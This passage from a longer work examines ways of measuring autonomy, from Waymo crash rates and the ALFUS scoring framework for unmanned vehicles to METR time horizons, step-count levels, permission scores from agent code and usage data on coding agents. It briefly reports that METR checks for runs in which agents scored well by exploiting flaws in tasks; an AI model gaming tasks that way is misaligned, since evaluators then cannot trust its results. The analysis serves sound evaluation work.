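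The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is a matter of judgment. Still, their result agrees with Waymo's finding that the cars crash much less often than human drivers do.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. This can't explain the whole difference in injury rates, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

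Breaking the crashes down by type gives a better idea of which uncertainties the cars can handle. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, though with only 13 such crashes this difference could be due to chance. It makes sense that the cars are better at avoiding what is in front of them, since a car waiting at a red light can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

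These miles provide little evidence of how the cars would handle conditions outside their operational design domain. Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways without a human driver during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo also notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. The cars might cope well with a Minneapolis winter, but 271 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles and similar cities are not evidence that they would.

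Crash statistics can also miss failures within the domain. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025 to correct this. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began investigating in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the incidents don't raise its crash rate, even though the cars have to stop for school buses.

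## Scoring unmanned vehicles by mission, environment and human independence

An army may want unmanned vehicles to scout roads, carry supplies and search rubble, and it has to specify how much autonomy each one needs before anyone builds it. In July 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited people from more than 20 government organisations to work out a common way to specify autonomy. They called their framework Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. From 2004 the group worked with contractors on the US Army's Future Combat System, which included a large family of planned robots, and by the end of 2007 it had held 17 workshops.

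*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) defines autonomy as an unmanned system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act in an integrated way to achieve "its goals as assigned". A vehicle can therefore be autonomous without choosing its own goals.

### The three axes

ALFUS describes a vehicle by the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environments, and its independence from people. These three axes roughly match the goals, uncertainties and interventions in Antsaklis's formulas, although each formula combines only two of them.

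In ALFUS, "level of autonomy" means human independence alone, though the group originally used the term for all three axes. The three axes together now describe a vehicle's "contextual autonomous capability". The group wanted to score mission and environment as well because a washing machine, which needs no help during a cycle, would score highly on human independence alone.

Each axis runs from 0 to 10. In shortened form, the reference levels are:

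| Level | Mission | Environment | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Control the vehicle remotely |
| 1–3 | Tasks for one subsystem | Static and simple, with low risks | Make the decisions and set waypoints, for 66–95% of the time |
| 4–6 | Tasks for one vehicle, with limited replanning | Changing but simple, with medium risks | Approve decisions and set tactical goals, for 36–65% of the time |
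| 7–9 | Team missions, with much replanning | Complex, hostile and changing fast | Set strategic goals, for 6–35% of the time |
| 10 | Missions for teams of teams, planned entirely in real time | Most change and least margin for error | Almost nothing |

Several metrics contribute to each axis. The mission metrics include the number of subtasks, how closely vehicles must collaborate, and how much of the mission the vehicle can do without a prior plan. The metrics for human independence include the share of the mission during which people intervene, the share of the plan they prepare, and their workload. The group had not decided whether to measure workload by the number of screens, the number of mouse clicks or the time an operator can safely look away.

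The environmental metrics cover how fast conditions change and how well the vehicle can observe them. The group also drafted lists of physical factors, such as soil type and the number of obstacles per square kilometre. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these lists leave a lot out. Soil type alone, for example, doesn't determine the level of difficulty, because a light vehicle might cross clay easily until heavy rain makes even simple manoeuvres almost impossible.

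### The solution ratio

To avoid listing every kind of soil and obstacle, the group also proposed a general measure of environmental complexity:

Solution ratio = possible moves / correct moves

A correct move is one that serves the mission. Suppose a robot can move in eight directions. In the middle of a large flat field, all eight are correct, so the ratio is 8/8 = 1. If rocks block six of them, it is 8/2 = 4. If no direction is correct, the environment is infinitely complex. A broken robot that can't move at all has a ratio of 0/0, which is undefined.

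The ratio doesn't show how hard a correct move is to carry out. A railway and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, although the tunnel is much harder to get through. Huang and colleagues therefore add a level of difficulty, which ranges from open space to places beyond the vehicle's physical capability. A bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle would be "highly restrictive".

The number of possible moves depends on the robot, although Huang and colleagues present the ratio as independent of any particular system. On a straight canal path where only one of the eight directions is correct, the ratio is 8. If someone lays rails along the path, a robot that can only roll forward has a ratio of 1 in the same place. This is reasonable, since rails remove many ways to go wrong, but it means the ratio is a property of the robot and its surroundings together.

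Combining ratios over a whole mission is also awkward. The group planned to divide the terrain into areas and accumulate their ratios, but it hadn't decided how big the areas should be. If the ratios are added, one area with no correct move makes the entire mission infinitely complex. The group's summary of the levels also inverts the ratio, dividing correct moves by possible moves, so the hardest environments have the lowest values.

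### From subtasks to a score

An ALFUS assessment has four steps:

1. Choose the metrics that apply, and give each a weight.
2. Break the mission down into tasks and subtasks until they are simple enough to score.
3. Score each of the simplest subtasks on every metric.
4. Average the weighted scores to get a score for each larger task, and continue up to the whole mission.

The group's example is a mission to reconnoitre a route. One subtask, moving to a position at a safe distance, scores 6 on one metric with a weight of 1, and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2. Its combined score is

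(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The group's method divides the weighted sum by the number of metrics. An ordinary weighted average divides it by the sum of the weights, which gives 15.6/2.2, or about 7.1. With the group's method, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11 on a ten-point scale. Raising every weight would also raise every score, even if the vehicle stayed the same.

Huang and colleagues leave open whether the weights should add up to a fixed amount. Elsewhere in the document, they allow only weights of 0 and 1 until someone writes guidelines. Under that restriction, the combined score would be 7.

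They also warn that an average isn't always appropriate. Suppose a scout vehicle scores 8 for tactical behaviour but only 2 for perception. The average is 5, but good tactics are of little use to a vehicle that can't recognise an enemy position. In such cases they recommend using the lower score, which here is 2.

### Adding or multiplying the axes

An assessor who wants a single result still has to combine the three scores. Huang and colleagues consider three designs, with scores for mission, environment and human independence in that order: (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6). The first is average on every axis. The second does a simple job in a moderately difficult environment with little human help, and the third carries out a team mission on easy ground.

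Each design's scores add up to 15, and Huang and colleagues ask whether this makes the three equally capable. Multiplying the scores instead gives 125, 80 and 84, which puts the balanced design well above the others. No design scores at least as high as another on every axis, so the scores alone don't rank them. The result depends on the formula, and ordinal scores don't justify either adding or multiplying.

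An appendix to the framework describes a trial method that scores each axis from 0 to 3 and adds the three scores to get a level from 0 to 9. Level 10 is kept separate as the ultimate goal. A vehicle that scores 2 on every axis is at level 6. But a vehicle that scores 3 for mission, 3 for environment and 0 for human independence is also at level 6, even though a person controls it remotely throughout and few people would call it autonomous.

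Multiplying the scores would give the remotely controlled vehicle 0, which seems right. It would also give 0 to a vehicle that does a complicated job without help in a static, simple environment, which is harder to accept.

Huang and colleagues didn't settle on a formula. They greyed out the single number in their diagram of the framework because the group generally considered it "over simplified". They preferred to report the three axis scores separately, which keeps the information a buyer needs to choose between the designs.

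### Ants, ditches and bridges

Even with separate scores for each axis, people at the workshops kept asking whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot when neither needs an operator. Huang and colleagues answer that the two might have the same score, but in totally different contexts. The ant could score 10 for human independence, but that score means little without the scores for mission and environment.

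Physical size raises a similar question. A large ground vehicle can cross a wide ditch that stops a small one, but it can't cross a narrow bridge. The group couldn't decide which vehicle should score higher overall, or whether a ground vehicle should lose points because it can't fly. One option was to compare vehicles only within a category, such as aircraft or vehicles for icy ground. That would require deciding how narrow the categories should be, such as whether helicopters belong with fixed-wing aircraft.

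The axes also overlap. Difficult surroundings tend to make a mission more complex. In a search for survivors, for example, the rubble is part of the environment, but finding a way through it is also much of the mission. The group considered merging the mission and environment axes but kept them separate. Its members also disagreed about whether a mission becomes more or less complex when a person helps. Some argued that people and machines break a task down differently, while others argued that the mission requires the same things whoever does it.

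Better hardware could raise a vehicle's scores too. A longer arm lets a robot reach more objects, and a faster processor may let it plan more complicated missions. Huang and colleagues discuss a "hidden" fourth axis to capture such differences in the performer, which might need a new set of metrics.

The group's vocabulary proved more useful than its scores. Huang (2008) reports in the terminology volume of *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* that several standards for unmanned systems had cited or adopted the terms. According to NIST slides, the group joined an SAE committee on performance measures in January 2008. NIST has since stopped updating its *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems* page (2010).

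### Testing a vehicle without a mission

ALFUS requires a lot of testing because a vehicle's score depends on its missions and environments. Huang and colleagues themselves worried that scoring a vehicle fully might mean breaking down every mission in every required condition. RoboticLab's course page *Autonomy levels* adds that ALFUS has no standard way to break down tasks and no common scoring scales, so competing companies could score the same vehicle differently.

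Durst, Gray and Trentini (2011), in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level*, proposed testing a ground vehicle's components independently of any mission or environment. They called the result the vehicle's non-contextual autonomous potential. Durst, Gray and Trentini (2013), in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, applied the same approach to unmanned systems in general. The 2013 model gives each system a single number on a scale from fully non-autonomous to fully autonomous.

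This could save a manufacturer a lot of work, but the number doesn't show whether the vehicle will succeed. RoboticLab explains that a vehicle that completely fails its mission without any help has the same autonomy level as one that succeeds. Under Antsaklis's definition, the failed vehicle wouldn't be autonomous with respect to that mission.

*A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (Durst, Gray and colleagues, 2014) proposed a separate measure of success. This "mission performance potential" predicts how well a vehicle could do a particular mission at a given level of autonomy. It allows for the possibility that more autonomy can make performance worse. For example, a drone might follow a target better if a person first picks the target out of a crowd. Durst and colleagues calculated the measure for a drone tracking a target and compared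 it with field test results. They also wrote that nobody had yet produced a definitive measure of autonomy that the field had validated and adopted.

### Comparing each capability with a requirement

Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, start from what a task requires. An assessor lists the capabilities the task needs, and for each one the largest acceptable error and the longest acceptable response time. The assessor then measures the robot and calculates

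r = (allowed error / actual error)²

s = allowed response time / actual response time

If r or s is below 1, the robot lacks that capability for the task. If the robot has every capability, its degree of autonomy is

D = 1 / Σ [1 / (r × s²)]

where the sum runs over all the capabilities.

Gyagenda and Roth apply this to two hypothetical cars, A and B, with seven capabilities such as steering, speed control and object detection. On motorways, a car's sideways position must be accurate to within 0.57 metres, and the car must update its position control 150 times a second. Car A is accurate to 0.3 metres and updates 200 times a second, so r is 3.61 and s is 1.33. This capability adds about 0.16 to the sum. All seven add up to about 1.26, so car A's degree of autonomy is 1/1.26, or 0.795.

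Car B scores only 0.576 on motorways, even though its position errors are half of car A's or less. Its control of sideways speed barely meets the requirement, and this capability makes up half of its sum. A weak capability therefore lowers the score more under this formula than it would in a simple average.

The framework also gives each car a level from 0 to 4, based on where it meets the requirements. Car B is at level 4 because it meets them both on motorways and in built-up areas. Car A is at level 2 because its position along the road can be off by one metre, and the limit in built-up areas is 0.29 metres. Car A has a larger margin on motorways, but car B would rank higher under Antsaklis's definition, since extra precision on a motorway doesn't help car A drive through a town.

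The degree also depends on how the assessor lists the capabilities. A car that exactly meets seven requirements gets 1/7, or 0.14. If the assessor splits one capability into two, and the car exactly meets both, its degree drops to 1/8. The same problem arises when people count goals, except that a longer list of capabilities lowers the score instead of raising it.

For object detection, which either succeeds or fails, Gyagenda and Roth replace the squared error with the variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A detector that finds 98% of objects has the same variance, 0.0196, as one that finds only 2%. Both would pass under this formula, so an assessor would also have to check the success rate.

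Gyagenda and Roth acknowledge that their method assumes a known environment, normally distributed errors and capabilities that are always available, and that these assumptions may be impractical for some uses. A car could also meet all seven requirements and still drive into a flood if none of them covered water. Gyagenda and Roth also examined the rules of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, in which robots searched underground spaces for objects. The rules required a robot to locate each object to within 5 metres, but left most of the other requirements to the competing teams.

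### Scoring behaviour from outside

Other researchers tried to measure autonomy from what a system does. Hrabia, Masuch and Albayrak (2015), in *A Metrics Framework for Quantifying Autonomy in Complex Systems*, designed a framework for settings where several systems work together, and illustrated it with an example. Its dimensions include adaptation, perception, planning, reasoning, learning and decision-making. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, points out that the framework combines the results into one normalised score but doesn't connect it to any of the usual levels of autonomy.

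*Quantifying Turing* (Meakin, 2021) revises the three axes of ALFUS so that they no longer overlap. According to Pittman, Meakin measures independence by comparing how often the environment changes with how often a supervisor steps in. If there are 50 changes and the supervisor steps in five times, the system handles 45 of them alone, or 90%. An assessor has to decide what counts as a change, because counting every gust of wind would make almost any drone look independent.

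Pittman wants to judge systems that an observer knows nothing about, such as an unfamiliar drone. The observer records the system's actions as a sequence and compares them with a table of what a person would do. The score is the edit distance, roughly the number of actions one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. Pittman treats a larger distance as a sign of more autonomy. In his illustration, a score below 2 means at least level 1 on the SAE scale, and a score between 4 and 4.9 means at least level 4.

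It's hard to see why acting less like a person should indicate autonomy. Suppose a person would take a corner by slowing down, turning left and speeding up. A driverless car that did the same would score 0 and get level 1. A faulty car might slow down, speed up, slow down, turn left, speed up, slow down and speed up again. With one point for each extra action, it would score 4 and get level 4. A person driving badly by remote control could get the same result.

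Pittman presents the measure as theoretical and hasn't tested it. He notes that it needs good sensor data, that an adversary could mislead it, and that it covers only actions for which someone has recorded a human equivalent.

### Levels for spacecraft

*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) returns to a simple scale from 0 to 5, modelled on those for cars and aircraft. A Level 0 spacecraft can only switch itself to a safe mode when something goes wrong. At Level 1 it also keeps the ground informed about its situation, and at Level 2 it forecasts risks and suggests what to do. At Level 3 it can deal with faults without approval but still needs approval for mission plans. At Level 4 it carries out its own mission plans and reports back, and at Level 5 it also sets the parameters of its missions, with only occasional monitoring.

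The scale mixes different senses of autonomy. A Level 2 spacecraft may already be able to fix a fault, so moving it to Level 3 could require only permission from the ground, which would change its granted autonomy. Level 5 partly concerns who sets the goals.

Baker and Phillips use similar levels for ground stations, groups of spacecraft and the military users they serve. They rate groups separately because Clough's aircraft scale implies that each member of a group must already be highly autonomous, whereas some satellites in a mixed group may do an important job without much autonomy. Baker and Phillips decline to define autonomy and say that the levels provide little help to designers, but they expect the levels to be useful for explaining a satellite's abilities to lawmakers and the public.

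### What assessors have tried the measures on

The proposals differ greatly in how much an assessor has to know:

| Proposal | What the assessor needs | Tried on |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A mission broken into subtasks, with scores and weights | An example reconnaissance mission |
| Durst and colleagues (mission performance) | A mission and a level of autonomy | A target-tracking drone, with field tests |
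| Hrabia and colleagues | Scores on several dimensions | An illustrative example |
| Gyagenda and Roth | Required and actual errors and response times | Two hypothetical cars and the rules of a contest |
| Pittman | Observed actions and a table of human ones | Nothing yet |
| Baker and Phillips | A description of what the spacecraft and the ground each decide | Nothing yet |

The tracking drone is the only example compared with a real vehicle, and that comparison tests predicted performance, not a level of autonomy. There is better evidence about some of the older scales. Gyagenda and Roth describe a trial in which Clothier, Williams and Perez used ten frameworks, including ALFUS and Clough's scale, to classify six unmanned aircraft. Only four frameworks could classify all six, and only one did so unambiguously. That framework still did not distinguish aircraft that could fly unsupervised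 from those that needed supervision or were flown entirely by remote control.

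## Measuring the autonomy of AI software agents

Software agents are much easier to test than unmanned vehicles, because an evaluator can run the same task many times and record every action. Researchers have therefore tried their measures on real agents, which few designers of vehicle scoring schemes managed to do. But the measures cover different kinds of autonomy. A coding agent might be able to repair a program and publish the new version by itself (capable autonomy), have permission only to propose the repair (granted autonomy), and in practice stop after every file because its user likes to check the work (exercised autonomy).

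*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, and treats goal-directed behaviour as a separate dimension. The main measures of capable autonomy count only tasks that the agent completes successfully, so they combine the two dimensions, as Antsaklis's definition does.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates an agent by the difficulty of the tasks it can complete alone, and rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the agent has an even chance of success. METR works it out in three steps:

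1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs the agent six times on each task without human help, and checks for runs in which the agent got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

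The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t the human time, h the 50% horizon, and b a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 5 hours and b is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 75 minutes, and at 20% of those that take 20 hours. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 3 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 300 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 1% at even one task length.

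The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and METR explicitly rejects reading it as the length of time an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a five-hour horizon might take one hour to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

An even chance of success can also be an average over tasks that an agent always completes and tasks that it always fails. An agent based on GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two agents with the same horizon could therefore succeed at largely different tasks, in which case neither would rank above the other under Antsaklis's definition.

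*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with answers that evaluators can check.

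The update also covers work that is harder to score. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at hard-to-score work too, but a model that can do three working days' worth of checkable software tasks evidently can't yet be relied on to design a useful evaluation.

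METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends in these domains, but different horizons. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a horizon means little unless the evaluator also states the kind of task.

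In Antsaklis's terms, METR varies the goals by using tasks of different lengths, and it allows no outside help. It doesn't vary uncertainty separately, though longer tasks probably involve more of it, since a programmer often can't predict what fixing one fault will reveal. But METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success, so that they are fair to both people and agents. Real work depends more on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A time horizon also doesn't show whether an agent that completes a ten-hour task would still complete it if a website it relied on went down halfway through.

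### How far to trust the hours

METR's results depend on which tasks it includes and which people it times, even though hours look like a more solid unit than the points in ALFUS. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, mostly because the tasks were different. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new collection that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

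The figures for strong models are imprecise because there are so few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the number literally. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about the human times. If METR's testers were faster or slower than average by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of about 2.3, so a five-hour horizon could be anything from 2.2 to 11.5 hours. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR suspects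 that its horizons are instead too long, because its testers know less about each task than somebody who does similar work every day, and so probably take longer.

The doubling time is more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger testers, which could affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check this.

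Even if task times were measured perfectly, equal proportional increases in the time horizon wouldn't be equal improvements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

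*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If this is right, a ten-hour horizon is good evidence that a model is more capable than one with a five-hour horizon, but not that it is twice as capable, let alone twice as autonomous.

### Counting steps instead of hours

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object that human completion time reflects differences in human ability as well as the difficulty of the task. The factor of 2.3 gives their objection some support. They also reject counting an agent's individual actions, because one agent may need ten mouse clicks where another needs a single command.

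They count steps with a purpose instead. Their procedure takes the record of an agent's work and groups low-level actions into steps, such as adjusting the fonts of a title, and groups these into larger ones, such as editing the layout. The complexity of a task is the number of the smallest steps in it. An agent's level of autonomy is then

Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

where SR(k) is the share of tasks of complexity k that the agent completes, and H is the success rate the user requires.

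Wang and colleagues drew on 43 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, with 72,342 tasks in total. They used a government database of occupations to compare a sample of 10,288 tasks with the American labour market. Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of employment. Legal work makes up 0.3% of the benchmark examples, although 70% of legal work is digital.

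This imbalance also affects the autonomy levels. Outside computing, business and office work, the benchmarks have few tasks with a complexity above 6. An agent can't reach level 10 in legal work, however good it is, if nobody has written a legal task with ten steps.

The formula has a more basic flaw. Suppose H is 0.8, and an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks at level 1, 70% at level 2 and 82% at level 3. The highest level that meets the threshold is 3, so the agent's autonomy is 3, even though it fails at level 2. A manager who took this to mean that the agent could handle anything up to level 3 would see three in ten of the level 2 tasks go wrong. A stricter formula would require success at all the lower levels too:

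Autonomy = max { k : SR(j) ≥ H for every j ≤ k }

This would put the agent at level 1. The problem could easily arise in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled particularly with simpler tasks that involved finding information or coordinating with others.

The 82% could also be due to luck. If it represents 82 successes in 100 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 80% would do at least as well more than a third of the time. Wang and colleagues say that an agent should pass the threshold "with statistical confidence", but their formula doesn't include this condition.

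Steps, like hours, aren't equal units. Changing a font is one step, and spotting a security flaw that experts have missed may also be one. To check their scale, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels, and it rated the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of the comparisons. This reasonably supports the order of the levels but doesn't show that they are evenly spaced.

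The measure also leaves out most of what Antsaklis means by uncertainty. Wang and colleagues follow an older theory that divides complexity into the number of steps, how the steps depend on one another, and how much the environment changes. They mainly count the steps, because the other two are hard to estimate from the description of a benchmark task. Booking a flight on a frozen copy of an airline's website could therefore have the same measured complexity as booking one while the seats are selling out, if both take five steps.

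When a task is beyond an agent's level, Wang and colleagues recommend dividing it into simpler ones. This can help, but the parts still have to work together. If an agent succeeds at each of five parts 80% of the time, it will succeed at all five only 33% of the time, assuming failures are independent and nobody corrects them along the way.

### Permissions in an agent's code

An agent's owner may allow it to do much less than it can, or more than it can do well. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues (2025) assess how much an agent is allowed to do from its orchestration code, the software that runs the AI model and connects it to its tools. They score the code for impact, broadly what the agent's actions can affect, and for oversight, or how people can supervise it. They demonstrated the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on several applications.

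The assessor doesn't have to run the agent, which reduces cost and risk. For example, a company can learn from an agent's code that the agent can change the company's payroll, without waiting for it to do so.

Suppose an agent can edit files but has to ask its user before each edit. A programmer can reduce oversight by deleting the instruction to ask, or increase the agent's potential impact by adding a tool for sending payments. Replacing the AI model with a much better one changes neither oversight nor potential impact if the rest of the code stays the same, so the method measures something close to granted autonomy alone.

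Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role and treat the power of an agent's tools as part of its agency, so they would probably object to including impact in a measure of autonomy. The objection is partly about terminology, because someone deciding whether to install an agent needs to know both what it can affect and who supervises it, regardless of whether both count as autonomy.

A more practical limitation is that the code may not include every restriction on an agent. For example, a company might give the agent a password that opens only one folder, or have an accountant review its payments at the end of the day. The code also can't show whether a person who has to approve every step actually reads the requests.

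### What agents do in use

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, analyzed 998,481 actions by its customers' agents and samples of about 500,000 sessions or turns from Claude Code, its own programming agent. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed. Only the longest turns have become much longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, and Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled and people came back from their holidays to more narrowly defined work.

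Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. Its main evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping at each model release. This suggests that something besides better models contributed, such as growing trust or more ambitious projects, but it doesn't show how much more autonomy the models could have handled.

In sessions run by Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. So people could intervene less without getting worse results, though better models may explain part of the improvement.

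The length of a turn is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the agent's speed. Anthropic offers a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes in this mode, so the agent would appear less autonomous despite doing the same work.

METR's and Anthropic's figures measure different things, so the gap between them isn't meaningful. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly 5 hours, based on how long a person would need for a task. Anthropic's figure of about 42 minutes, the 99.9th percentile for turns in Claude Code, is how long the agent ran. Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable.

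Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from beginners. By default, the user has to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

These findings are consistent if experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving its actions in advance. A beginner who checks every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and seldom needs to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. They grant the agent more autonomy, but a researcher who counted only interruptions would conclude that they grant it less. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

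Anthropic found something similar among its customers' agents. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

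Claude also rated the autonomy of each action from 1 to 10. Groups of actions that involved automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6, while small, well-defined jobs such as making restaurant reservations scored 3 or 4. The reminders score highly because nobody has to help, which is also why a washing machine seems autonomous. The rating doesn't measure how much can go wrong before the agent fails.

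A follow-up study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It builds on the earlier measurements but focuses on whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent through complex technical work.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counted completed tasks instead of minutes. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that staff gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimates that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring the training of models, but failed 75% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models.

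These figures reflect the choices of OpenAI's researchers as well as the ability of its agents. The success rate would rise if the researchers stopped assigning tasks the agents were bad at, even if the agents stayed the same. If the agents improved and the researchers gave them harder work in response, the success rate might not rise.

On METR's curve with b at 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon should succeed at 90% of three-hour tasks, well above the 46% that OpenAI reported on tasks of two to four hours. But the two organisations tested different agents on different work. METR's longest horizon comes from tasks with checkable answers, whereas OpenAI's tasks came from ongoing research. METR has also found that agents' results get much worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

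### Why one scale won't work

The five main measures vary different things:

| Measure | Kind of autonomy | Goals | Uncertainty | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Capable | Vary in length | Not varied separately | None | Hours of human work |
| Wang and colleagues' level | Capable | Vary in number of steps | Environmental change left out | None | Number of steps |
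| Cihon and colleagues' code scores | Granted | Not tested | Not tested | Varies with the oversight in the code | Scores for impact and oversight |
| Anthropic's turn length | Exercised | Whatever users ask for | Whatever occurs | Ends the turn | Minutes of agent time |
| OpenAI's completion rate | Exercised, partly capable | Research tasks of two to four hours | Whatever occurs | None in a successful task | Percentage of tasks |

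Results from different measures cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. An hour of human work might involve two steps or twenty, and a faster agent does more in a minute. Neither hours nor steps can be converted into permissions, because an owner can change an agent's permissions in seconds without affecting its abilities.

Converting every result to a score out of 10 and taking the average can hide important differences between agents. An agent that scores 9 for capability and 2 for permissions has the same average, 5.5, as one that scores 2 for capability and 9 for permissions. The first is skilled but has to ask before doing anything, while the second is incompetent and unrestrained. Bradshaw and colleagues would call the first a case of under-reliance and the second a case of over-trust. The owner should probably give the first agent more freedom and the second one less.

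None of the five measures varies uncertainty while keeping the goals and the amount of help the same, the comparison most directly implied by Antsaklis's definition. This would be fairly easy to do with software. An evaluator could choose 20 tasks and run each one under normal conditions, with an outdated manual, with a website that keeps failing, and with both problems at once. Running each task six times under each condition would take 480 runs, less than half of the roughly 1,000 that METR makes to evaluate a model. The results would show which problems each agent could cope with, and whether one agent coped with everything that another did.

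## What counts as intervention and where the system ends

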